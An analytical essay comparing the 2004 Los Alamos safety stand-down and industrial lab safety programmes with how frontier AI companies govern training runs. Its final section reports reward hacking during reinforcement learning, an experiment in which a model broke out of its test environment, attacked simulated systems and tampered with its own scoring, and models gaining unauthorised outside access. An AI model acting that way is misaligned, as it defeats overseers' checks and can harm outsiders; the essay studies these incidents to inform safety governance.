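| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all of them restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | Late August to November 2004 |
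| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | October 2004 to February 2005 |

The high-risk group mixed safety with security, since a classified disk can't injure anyone.

Before low-risk work could resume, each employee had to meet a supervisor, commit to the safety and security rules, and finish some reading and training. Riskier work required a self-assessment, a review by a board of senior managers and NNSA officials, and approval from Nanos and the manager of NNSA's local office. High-risk work also needed an independent review of the facility. Some critical activities, including explosives tests, continued throughout under special supervision, and the last of them returned to normal in May 2005.

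The self-assessments found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. GAO does not separate safety problems from security problems or say how serious each was, so the total is a poor measure of danger. The 430 are a better indication, because managers thought these problems had to be fixed first even though they were under pressure to restart.

### Why nobody knows what it cost

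The laboratory put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, and NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. Neither figure is accurate, because the laboratory did not record how much time people spent on the stand-down until January 2005, by which time most work had restarted.

The laboratory estimated the cost from each unit's daily wage bill, its managers' guesses about how staff divided their time between risk levels, and the dates when each level restarted. NNSA counted a unit's whole wage bill until all of its work had restarted. GAO illustrated the difference with an invented unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spent 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work:

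| What had restarted | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA's method overstates the cost because it counts people as idle even when they had been back at work for months. The laboratory's estimate is probably too low. It left out the administrative work that supported the suspended activities, which would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. It also left out some of the time people spent on restarting, such as the four months or more that the review board's 15 members spent on it. Neither total includes the cost of fixing the remaining 3,047 problems or the later cost of delays. The true figure is probably between $155 million and $370 million, but a later summary gives $370 million as the actual cost.

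The government lost work during the stand-down. A laboratory spokesman said that the focus on safety and security had cost nothing beyond normal spending, which is partly true because the government would have paid most of the wages anyway. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 components that depended on parts from Los Alamos. International nuclear inspectors missed a training course, and some went into the field without it. The stand-down also delayed safety work elsewhere. Staff at Pantex, a weapons assembly plant, needed information stored on classified disks at Los Alamos to finish studying the hazards of handling two weapons, and fell about three months behind on one and six on the other. Some scientists used the time to write papers or catch up on postponed work. Programme managers told GAO that almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September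 2005.

### The disks that had never existed

In mid-August 2004, news reports suggested that the laboratory had mixed up its bar codes and that no disks were missing. The Energy Department later concluded that staff had recorded bar codes for disks that never existed, and a separate FBI investigation supported this, according to *Nuke Lab Fee Slashed* (2005).

NNSA (2005) announced on 28 January 2005 that it would pay the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million for managing the laboratory in the fiscal year that ended in September 2004. This was the largest such fee cut ever for a national laboratory. NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, said the disk affair had revealed unacceptable weaknesses in the control of classified material, but that the safety weaknesses concerned him even more. The reason for the penalty therefore remained after the bar-code finding. Not being able to tell whether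 a disk existed was still a security problem, although the finding removed much of the case that scientists had been careless with secrets.

By then many employees had turned against Nanos. They complained about him on a weblog started by a staff member, Douglas Roberts, and dozens, most of them anonymous, signed an online petition for his resignation. On 6 May 2005, Nanos announced that he was leaving for a Pentagon agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Head of Troubled Los Alamos Lab Resigns* reported that, according to the university, the decision was his own. The article credited him with cutting administrative costs and restarting production of plutonium bomb parts. *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (Dawson, 2005) reported that many on the weblog applauded the news.

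### Was Los Alamos more dangerous than similar laboratories?

The best-known defence of the scientists came from Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian (2004) compared injury rates and found that from 2000 onwards Los Alamos had lower rates than comparable Energy Department laboratories and even DuPont, the chemical company known for its safety. In 2003 Los Alamos had 1.9 injuries per 100 person-years, compared with 2.3 at Oak Ridge, 3.2 at Sandia and 3.3 at Lawrence Livermore.

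Lee McAtee, who was in charge of health and safety at Los Alamos, disagreed in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). He compared the laboratory with all 27 of the department's research contractors, whose average was 1.7. He also said that the rate at Los Alamos had fallen to 1.5 in 2001 and then risen again. In Holian's figures, the rate was 1.8 in 2001 and barely changed between 2000 and 2003. A safety consultant to the laboratory pointed out that it still had 250 to 300 significant injuries a year. For about 14,000 workers, that is equivalent to a rate of about 1.9.

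These comparisons suggest that Los Alamos was about average, or better than average among laboratories that do similar work. They don't suggest that its workforce was unusually reckless.

But the rate is of little use for judging the most serious dangers. It counts injuries and illnesses that need medical treatment among everyone on site, including office staff and construction workers. It gives a cut that needs stitches the same weight as a damaged retina and leaves out near misses. In March 2004 a crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers, but the rate would not have risen unless someone needed treatment. Holian wrote that the statistics for serious accidents and near misses showed much the same pattern, but he didn't give them. He also suggested that a good injury record might reflect care with secrets. This is a weak argument, because people can handle acid safely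 and still keep poor records of their disks.

### Did injuries increase during the stand-down?

In his reply to the letters, Holian reported that the injury rate rose from 2.0 for January to June 2004 to 2.5 for January to September. Both figures cover the year to date, so the rate for July to September alone must have been higher, at about 3.5 if people worked about the same number of hours each month. For 14,000 workers, that would mean roughly 120 injuries in those three months, compared with 70 at the earlier rate. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

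Holian thought that stress from rushing to meet artificial deadlines had probably contributed. People may also have reported minor injuries they would once have ignored, since every supervisor was talking to staff about safety, or they may have been hurt while clearing out rooms. The period also includes the first two weeks of July, before the stand-down began. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they provide no evidence that stopping work made people safer in the short term.

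### Was the culture bad?

GAO reported a worsening trend at the laboratory, which had 81 reportable incidents in fiscal year 2002 and 98 in the year to June 2004. These totals combine safety, security and environmental incidents. A difference of that size would arise about one time in five if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence of worsening.

The evidence about attitudes is stronger. Laboratory officials told GAO that the problem was a long-standing belief that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, rather than a lack of rules or ignorance of them. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had found that employees considered excessive safety, security and environmental rules an obstacle to their scientific work. The manager of NNSA's local office, who had arrived in April 2004, thought Los Alamos was ten years behind other Energy Department sites in its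 safety practices. Most of these views came from managers defending an unpopular decision, but the 2001 report predates that decision.

Rhon Keinigs, a weapons physicist, objected that one security incident, especially one that had probably not happened, could not define a culture. The supposed incident involved disks, and he was right to doubt it. According to *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had studied weapons scientists since the 1980s, later argued that officials had mistaken a structural and management problem for a cultural one.

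The laser investigation partly supports Gusterson. Tarantino and colleagues directly blamed the PI's unsafe habits, but considered the laboratory's failure to monitor its workers the main management failure. The laboratory didn't require managers to watch every worker or visit every room, and group leaders often had too many people to supervise. Any manager who had walked into the PI's laboratory would have seen blocked exits and badly stored gas cylinders. The same division also had a chemical explosion in 2002 and an acid splash in 2003. These findings are good evidence that some scientists worked with too little supervision and had become used to ignoring precautions, but they don't justify calling the whole staff cowboys.

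### Should Nanos have stopped everything?

Nanos had reason to think smaller measures would fail. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, reported that he had launched a safety campaign soon after he arrived in 2003. After a plutonium exposure that August, the laboratory stopped some work at its plutonium facility, but by the following July it had not fully corrected the causes. In April 2004 the chemistry division closed for a day to tidy up, yet investigators found the PI's room cluttered that summer. According to McAtee, Nanos stopped all work because he doubted the laboratory had identified its risks.

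However, this argument applies mainly to the 43 moderate- and high-risk activities. Nanos had already stopped work with classified disks on 15 July, so extending the order to everyone else did little for security. Stopping the work of employees such as accountants also did little for safety. The head of NNSA's local office had suggested a series of shorter stand-downs at individual facilities, though he later endorsed the decision to stop everything. GAO found it reasonable for the government to reimburse almost all the costs, but did not examine whether a narrower stop would have worked as well.

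A better order would probably have stopped only the moderate- and high-risk work and let everyone else keep working while their supervisors spoke to them. This would have saved less than one might expect, because almost all the low-risk work resumed within about a month. Most of the longer delays came from checking dangerous facilities and accounting for classified disks, which a narrower order would also have required.

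### Did blaming everyone discourage reporting?

Tarantino and colleagues recommended ways for people to report unsafe acts and near misses to each other and their managers without punishment. But Nanos was threatening to fire people and, by Holian's account, to close the laboratory after any further safety or security infraction. Those threats would have given the co-worker who had noticed the PI's bare eyes even more reason to keep quiet, because a report could have gotten a colleague fired and perhaps put everyone else out of work.

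Staff trust in management was low. Most of the laboratory's subscribers to Physics Today (59% of 414) never received the December 2004 issue, which contained Holian's article. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) quoted Holian as saying that almost everybody assumed malice, though a couple of years earlier they would have blamed the mailroom. The laboratory denied holding the magazines back. Scientists told a university safety committee that managers gave plenty of orders but there was little communication from staff to management, and the laboratory's spokesman agreed that it needed to improve.

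It is harder to tell whether people reported fewer hazards after the stand-down. In June 2005, after Nanos had left, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them went to hospital but didn't tell management for seven weeks. But employees were already afraid to report problems before the stand-down. In July 2004 employees told the Los Angeles Times that the laboratory had taken away their work after they exposed problems or sued it. To find out whether Nanos made this fear worse, we would need to compare near-miss reports from before and after July 2004, and the published injury rates don't include near misses.

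### Later safety and security

Safety and security problems continued after the stand-down. In March 2005 several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off their protective equipment in a contaminated area. Security failed again in October 2006, when police found more than 1,000 pages of classified documents from the laboratory. The university paid $2.8 million to settle the matter, Fox News reported.

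A consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over the laboratory in June 2006. About a year later the laboratory set up teams of workers to take the lead on safety. Peabody (2009), in *Creating a strong safety culture*, credited them with "tremendous improvements", but she chaired the laboratory-wide team and was writing in the laboratory's own magazine. If safety did improve, the new managers and the workers' teams may have done more to improve it than the stand-down did. In November 2015 an invisible laser beam injured the eye of another junior researcher, a postdoc, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laser Incident Lessons Learned and Action List*.

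## Do industrial research laboratories have the same problem?

The Los Alamos physicist whose laser injured a student had managers who could fire him, yet his team leader had not been in the room for about nine months. Chemists at companies such as Dow and DuPont have managers too, and they also run reactions that nobody has tried before. If company laboratories do equally new work with far fewer injuries, the difference probably comes from how companies control research, and novelty is a poor excuse for accidents. This comparison is valid only if the research is about equally new and someone has counted the injuries fairly.

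### A new reaction at Dow

Dow has had a formal programme to prevent uncontrolled reactions since 1967. *The Essential Elements of a Successful Reactive Chemicals Program* (Frurip, 2012) explains how it works. Frurip, who was the company's technical leader in this field, gives the example of a new nitro compound that a chemist wants to make in five-litre glassware. Compounds of this type can release a lot of energy, so Dow would probably test the reaction even at laboratory scale, whereas it might not test a 5,000-litre mixture of salt water and an unreactive liquid.

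The person responsible for the project owns the reaction. The owner must identify the hazards, make sure everyone involved understands them, and investigate and report anything that goes wrong. Where possible, the owner should also choose a route that avoids the more dangerous intermediate compounds.

Dow's chemists start the safety work at a desk, asking how much energy a mixture could release and how fast, whether it stays stable over time, and what happens if they heat it. They estimate what they can and then heat a small sample in an instrument that measures the heat it gives off. If this quick, cheap test doesn't establish the safe limits, they run a slower and more expensive one. They want to find the "safe operating envelope", the range of conditions outside which people could get hurt.

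Every new project also needs a hazard review before it starts. The owner's team fills in a questionnaire covering about 25 subjects, such as flammability and waste. A standing committee of chemists, engineers and other experts from outside the facility then spends several hours or days going through the process with them. New facility leaders must have a review within 90 days of taking over, so they learn the hazards even if their predecessor has left.

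Later changes to the reaction go through management of change, as in a refinery. Frurip admits this may sound burdensome in research, and Dow scales the procedure down to fit the risk. Sometimes the chemist only has to talk to one independent colleague who knows the subject. Even that conversation would have given someone a chance to question the 10-gram batch at Texas Tech.

### Who makes the decision?

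Like a PI, the owner of a reaction at Dow makes the safety decisions. The owner does this once the tests and reviews are complete, and isn't allowed to hand the decisions over to the experts. But the owner can't skip the review. Dow's *Global Reactive Chemicals Standard* (1997), an internal document, makes owners responsible for responding promptly to every recommendation. It also requires laboratories to have a written policy for holding reviews every three years and whenever a new supervisor takes over.

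A company can also consider safety when it appraises, promotes or dismisses a chemist. The National Research Council suggested that universities could influence behaviour similarly by linking pay and promotion to measures such as near-miss reports and surprise inspections. Neither Frurip's paper nor the 1997 standard mentions appraisal, promotion or stop-work authority. Both are Dow's own accounts of how its system should work, and they describe how the company reviews a reaction but not what happens to a chemist who ignores the review.

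Training is more worthwhile for permanent staff because they will use it for longer. Evans reports in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?* that three industry executives claimed many companies give new graduates weeks of remedial safety training before letting them into a laboratory. In a presentation by Dow (2019), one recruit said they had never seen people routinely write procedures before experiments until they joined the company, and another remembered university researchers wearing sandals around strong acids. Dow used these remarks to promote its safety work, but they are consistent with the 2012 survey, in which industrial researchers were more likely than academics to wear protective equipment.

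### What Minnesota copied

Dow announced a pilot safety programme with the University of Minnesota's chemistry and chemical engineering departments in April 2012. The Joint Safety Team (2021), the student group that grew out of it, recalled that the laboratories had been cluttered, people had little training and used protective equipment poorly, and there had been several spills and evacuations. Dow had its own interest in making university laboratories safer. Occupational Health & Safety's *Dow Chemical. Penn State Announce Lab Safety Program* (2012) reported that the company was investing $25 million a year for ten years in research at 11 universities, and it also hired their graduates.

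Students visited Dow's site in Midland, Michigan, and adapted some of its practices. They inspected each other's laboratories, reported near misses, and introduced a short safety talk before academic presentations. *The Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, Twin Cities* (Bader, 2021) explains that each laboratory typically has a junior and a senior safety officer, so that the senior officer can pass on what they know before leaving.

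The students could not copy Dow's chain of command, so their inspections are only advisory, and the PI appoints the laboratory's safety officers from those who volunteer. Some PIs worried that the work took students away from research. Partly to address this concern, the department heads agreed in 2015 to keep funding the team as the students who had visited Dow were graduating. Committee members lose $40 of their stipend for each meeting they miss. In a discussion of Bader's article, one participant described taking Cornell students to see safety practices at Corning, the glass company, and hearing a similar complaint about time: "well, I missed a day in the lab for this".

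The student inspectors found fewer faults at first, but the team did not measure injury rates. The University of Minnesota's chemistry department still listed the team on its safety page in March 2026. Adrahtas and colleagues name nine other universities where student teams organise similar inspections.

Volunteers can therefore keep some industrial habits going at a university for more than a decade. But Minnesota didn't adopt line management, so we can't learn from its experience whether line management prevents accidents. UCLA came closer to adopting it. According to Jon Evans, the university's 2012 settlement required it to follow the industrial model, in which senior executives are legally responsible for laboratory safety. Afterwards, the University of California's heaviest users of dangerous compounds relied less on flammable ones. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how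 many people were hurt.

### Where "eleven times" came from

In 2013 three executives wrote to *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, and claimed that OSHA statistics showed researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. They called the facts "unequivocal". Lab Manager's *Safer Science* identifies the executives as Dow's chief technology officer and senior research executives from Corning and DuPont.

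The statistics did not show this. In *Source of the OSHA statement*, a mailing-list discussion, Kemsley (2016) recalled checking the figure as an editor at the magazine. The executives had compared the injury rate for everyone at academic institutions, including groundskeepers and dining-hall staff, with the rate for everyone at Dow. A Dow safety manager told her that its research laboratories had about the same rate as the rest of the company. Dow's overall rate may therefore have been close to its laboratory rate, but the universities' overall rate could have been far from theirs.

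Backus (2016), who ran the safety office at Washington University in St. Louis, had told the letter's lead author, William Banholzer of Dow, that it was unfair to compare a whole sector with one of the best companies. He pointed out that, by that method, the laboratories at DuPont and Corning would be three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab", although executives from both companies had signed the letter.

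Dow had used a different number a year earlier. Lab Manager's *Dow Shares Best Practices in Laboratory Safety with Pennsylvania State University* reported that working in a Dow laboratory was about seven times safer than working in a university one, based on OSHA data for 2010. When one rate is very low, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot. If universities had 2.2 injuries per 100 workers, a fall at Dow from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the ratio from about seven to 11.

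Similar claims are much older. A 1995 laboratory safety handbook put the accident rate in academic laboratories at 10 to 50 times the industrial rate. The estimate probably came from James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, who told Backus he had based his figures on surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. In 2003 Kaufman gave a range of 10 to 100 times, and in 2009 Slate attributed a figure of "hundreds of times" to him.

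In August 2016 the magazine finally added a note to the letter, in which it called the statistic inaccurate and said that no national figures exist for research laboratories specifically. The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2016) reprinted the note in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates*. That November, Undark quoted Banholzer, by then a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as still saying that university laboratories were less safe.

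### Why nobody knows the real ratio

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the number of people who could have been hurt or the hours they worked. Suppose a university with 10,000 employees records 220 injuries a year. Its rate is 2.2 per 100 employees, 11 times that of a company with 0.2 injuries per 100 workers.

Suppose that only 1,000 of those employees work in laboratories and that they had five of the injuries. Their rate is 0.5, two and a half times the company's. But another 1,000 people in the same laboratories are students who don't count as employees, and they had 35 injuries that nobody recorded. Including the students raises the rate to 2.0, ten times the company's. These numbers are invented, but they show that the published rates are consistent with either a modest gap or a very large one.

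Backus and Banholzer disagreed about this. Backus said that his university's laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the campus as a whole, and Banholzer replied that most universities leave students out of their injury rates. Robin Izzo, who ran Princeton's safety office, wrote in the same discussion that some universities count graduate students on stipends and others don't, and that most universities are exempt from reporting to the national survey. She added that several universities had compared their rates with those of companies known for safety and found no significant difference. University safety staff and Dow each have a reason to prefer their own result.

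Deaths are hard to hide, but even they don't settle whether industrial laboratories are safer than university ones. In *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, Ashbrook (2015) cites a memorial list of 18 deaths in US laboratories over ten years, four of them at universities. If the other 14 were all in industry, and industry had three and a half times as many laboratory workers as universities, the death rates would be identical.

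Companies also undercount incidents. Ray Cook, a safety consultant, warned in the 2016 discussion that managers who push for zero incidents give people a reason not to report them. Wright (2016), the United Steelworkers' safety director, replied that universities had just as much incentive to underreport. His union represents workers in both kinds of laboratory. He found the figure of 11 "unsupported by any evidence" but thought industrial laboratories were well ahead of university ones in training, protective equipment and hazard assessment. This is only his impression, but it deserves more weight than the executives' letter because a union has little reason to flatter employers.

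### Accidents at companies known for safety

A manager who can enforce a safety review can also push to get a product ready on time. In its 1997 standard, Dow expects people to apply safety requirements in a way that creates "competitive value" for the company, and Frurip warns that unnecessary tests add cost and delay. He is right that testing everything would be wasteful, but someone has to decide which tests are unnecessary, perhaps while a customer is waiting.

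A company with a good safety reputation can still have a disaster. In November 2014, about 18 months after a DuPont executive signed the letter, a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, killed four workers at the company's plant in La Porte, Texas. They worked in an insecticide production unit, not a research laboratory, so we can infer little from the accident about how DuPont managed new experiments. But it shows that strict procedures can fail even in repetitive work, which they suit best.

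Dow has also had trouble with unexpected reactions, as the title of van Gelder's 2019 paper, *Learning from Reactive Chemicals Incidents at Dow*, shows. *Application of Calorimetric Data in Reactive Chemicals Evaluations of Laboratory-Scale Processes* (2022), a conference paper about the company's programme, describes research at laboratory and pilot scale as "a unique challenge" for preventing incidents. A 2021 BioRAFT webinar biography described a Dow specialist as leading a worldwide effort to prevent accidents at laboratory scale. Dow had test equipment, experienced reviewers and line managers, but new work was evidently still a problem more than fifty years after the programme began.

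### Does governance matter more than novelty?

Dow's reviews support the lesson of Texas Tech, that even a new experiment can follow a standard safety procedure.

It is harder to show that managers' power to discipline chemists makes the work safer, because company research may simply be less varied. Moray Stark, a chemistry safety officer at the University of York, told Jon Evans that research universities work on a very wide range of topics, often in very new fields, while most companies keep to a fairly narrow field of chemistry. A chemist who has worked with one family of compounds for years will recognise dangers that a first-year student would miss, whoever is in charge.

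Size could matter as well. The National Research Council cites a survey in which organisations with fewer than 100 workers provided less safety training and carried out fewer inspections than larger ones. A university laboratory is similar in size to a small business, so Dow's advantage may come as much from its size as from its chain of command. A small chemical start-up would be a fairer comparison with a university laboratory.

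Scientists also choose where to work. In the discussion of Bader's article, one participant recalled an adviser who spent a sabbatical in industry and returned six months early because he didn't get along with the corporate world. If people who dislike supervision tend to stay in universities, part of the difference between industrial and academic laboratories comes from who works there, and giving professors a line manager might cause conflict without improving safety much.

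The comparison therefore weakens the excuse that the work is novel, but it doesn't show how much governance matters. A better test would follow chemists who move from universities to companies and record what they make, how many hours they spend at the bench, and every injury, including injuries to students.

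## Are frontier AI training runs experiments or operations?

At Dow, a chemist tests a new reaction in laboratory glassware, and a separate plant makes the product if it is worth selling. Companies that train frontier AI models don't separate experiments from production as clearly. Their largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks and lead straight to a product, much like production in a plant, but they also resemble experiments because nobody knows exactly how the finished model will behave.

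Whether a training run is an experiment or an operation affects how much control it is reasonable to ask for. A scientist running an experiment can object that a fixed procedure won't fit next week's work, but someone running an operation can't, and should expect permits, change reviews and shutdown procedures like those at a refinery. Whether a law applies can also depend on how the run is classified.

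### How a company makes a frontier model

Researchers train many small models to compare ideas, such as two ways of filtering text. They then apply the ideas that worked to a large pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the company gives the model automatically scored tasks, called RL environments, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, an environment might contain a faulty program and tests that a correct repair would pass. Many environments let the model run code or use other software.

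In the industry newsletter *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute much of the recent progress to this stage. They report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A company can therefore get several products from one pretraining run by doing further RL for each.

Evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves, employees start using it for their own work, and eventually the company releases it. These stages overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

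### Four questions for each stage

Work is operational rather than exploratory when people know the outcome in advance and repeat the procedure. It also matters whether the company can undo a mistake and whether the work can affect outsiders while it is running, because dangerous work needs containment whether it is called research or operations. The ratings below are the author's own classification, not a company's or regulator's.

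| Stage | Is the outcome known? | Is the procedure repeated? | Can the company reverse it? | Can it affect outsiders while running? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | No | It changes constantly | Yes, by deleting the model | Rarely | Experiment |
| Large pretraining run | Skill at predicting text, roughly; behaviour, much less | Mostly, at a larger scale | Yes, at the cost of computing time | Rarely, because the model only predicts text | Operation with an uncertain product |
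| RL | No | The software mostly, the tasks much less | Changes to the model, but not its actions outside the company | Yes, if the model can use tools and containment fails | Experiment on production equipment |
| Evaluation | No | Mostly | As for RL | As for RL | Experiment by a repeated method |
| Internal use | Partly | Yes | Access, but not a leak or damage | Yes | Operation |
| Release | Partly | Yes | Access to a model the company hosts, but not to published parameters | Yes | Operation |

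Pretraining comes closest to ordinary production. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately forecast how well the model would predict text, based on training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a model's accuracy at predicting text doesn't show whether it can find a security flaw in a web server. To learn that, evaluators need a model to test, much as the students at Texas Tech had to make their explosive before they could measure its sensitivity.

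OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Training and testing both count as research. These stages are a sensible way to schedule reviews, but they put a trial that one researcher could delete in the same category as the company's largest RL run.

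### The case for "experiment"

In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both are signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments.

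OpenAI was surprised at later stages. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of evaluations, it could no longer rule out that the hacking ability of Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical". This is the higher of the two danger levels in the company's safety policy.

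These cases support calling the work an experiment, but not everything about them was new. Anthropic had known about reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose tendency to do it went undetected until late in training. By 2026 reward hacking was a known hazard in new conditions, like the pure hydrogen that someone put into a glove box built for a safer mixture. Researchers could reasonably expect a model to find some trick wherever the scoring was faulty, though nobody could predict which one.

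Anthropic tested how much damage such faults can do by training a model on 80 real environments in which it had found them. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' (simulated) computers and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the faults and most environments in an ordinary run should be sound.

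### The case for "operation"

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and the review process, and every environment now had to meet an agreed specification. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Anyone who fixed an environment had to get it certified again before it could enter another training run.

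Most of this resembles how refineries are run. Each environment is a component with an owner, a specification and a certificate, and nobody may put a modified one back into service without a review. Management of change also suits a training pipeline better than a chemistry laboratory, because reviewers can compare a change with a settled design, which the software and task format provide.

Some of the faults were also ordinary operating errors, and preventing them required no new understanding of AI. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in a fraction of its runs. The company avoids this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to misconfigured software and also found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

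The new controls still depended on human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give the number of these cases or the total number of environments, so outsiders can't tell whether "over 10%" means dozens or thousands.

RL is therefore an experiment, because what the model will learn is uncertain, but the company runs it as an operation. That uncertainty is a good reason to watch the model closely, but it doesn't justify letting an unchecked task into the run.

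### What the companies stopped, and for how long

The pauses from July onwards followed incidents in which the companies' models gained unauthorised access to outside systems or the internet during testing or training. Anthropic's rollback and April freeze came earlier and had other causes.

| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to production RL environments | About a month |
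| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until the company had cleared each workload |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

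OpenAI's largest planned RL run was also on hold when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company wanted to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards first, using smaller training runs and evaluations.

OpenAI's response in July was narrower than the stand-down at Los Alamos, which included even accountants. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that work on customer products continued. OpenAI quickly restored a limited way for models to execute code, then went through the remaining workloads one by one and moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Los Alamos also restarted work according to risk.

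The companies say little about cost in their own accounts. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" without giving a total, but it estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it was monitoring. Unlike a two-week pause, this is a permanent expense.

A company can stop training more cleanly than a chemist can stop a reaction, but the procedure OpenAI described in August could still take an hour. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. By November, the company had a central control that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. People may still take half an hour to decide whether to give that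 order.

Restoring an earlier copy of the model is also only a partial remedy. It worked for Anthropic in February because the problem was confined to the model, but it can't undo access to someone else's computer. A flawed model may have written training data for other models or graded their work. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that OpenAI's later guidelines recommend tracking such uses so that staff can undo their effects.

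In a later pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any safety incident.

### Safety cases for a model that keeps changing

On 28 September, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI hoped that this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

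Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. This definition leaves out training, but the earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that OpenAI's guidelines cover only the RL stage, not internal use or release.

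A company arguing that an RL run won't harm outsiders might claim that the model can't reach the internet and that, if it did, monitors would notice and staff would stop the run in time. To support this, the company could show that a team had tried to break out and failed, that the monitors had caught violations planted to test them, and that practice shutdowns had been fast enough.

None of these claims requires the company to know what the model will learn, whereas an argument that the model can be trusted would. Similarly, a 50-milligram limit works for a new explosive even if nobody has measured its sensitivity. OpenAI's November policy fits this distinction between limits and trust. It relies mainly on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring during training, and gives more weight to the model's own good behaviour once employees or customers are using it.

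Safety cases are harder to apply to training because training changes the model. A refinery's safety case describes a plant that stays the same until someone modifies it, but an RL run is meant to produce a more capable model than the one the company tested at the start, so a sandbox that contained the model in the first week may not contain it in the last. OpenAI partly allows for this by recommending that companies test their sandboxes with copies of the model saved during training. It also suggests measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting limits beyond which a run may not proceed. A company could similarly require a new review if the model reached a certain score on tests of hacking ability.

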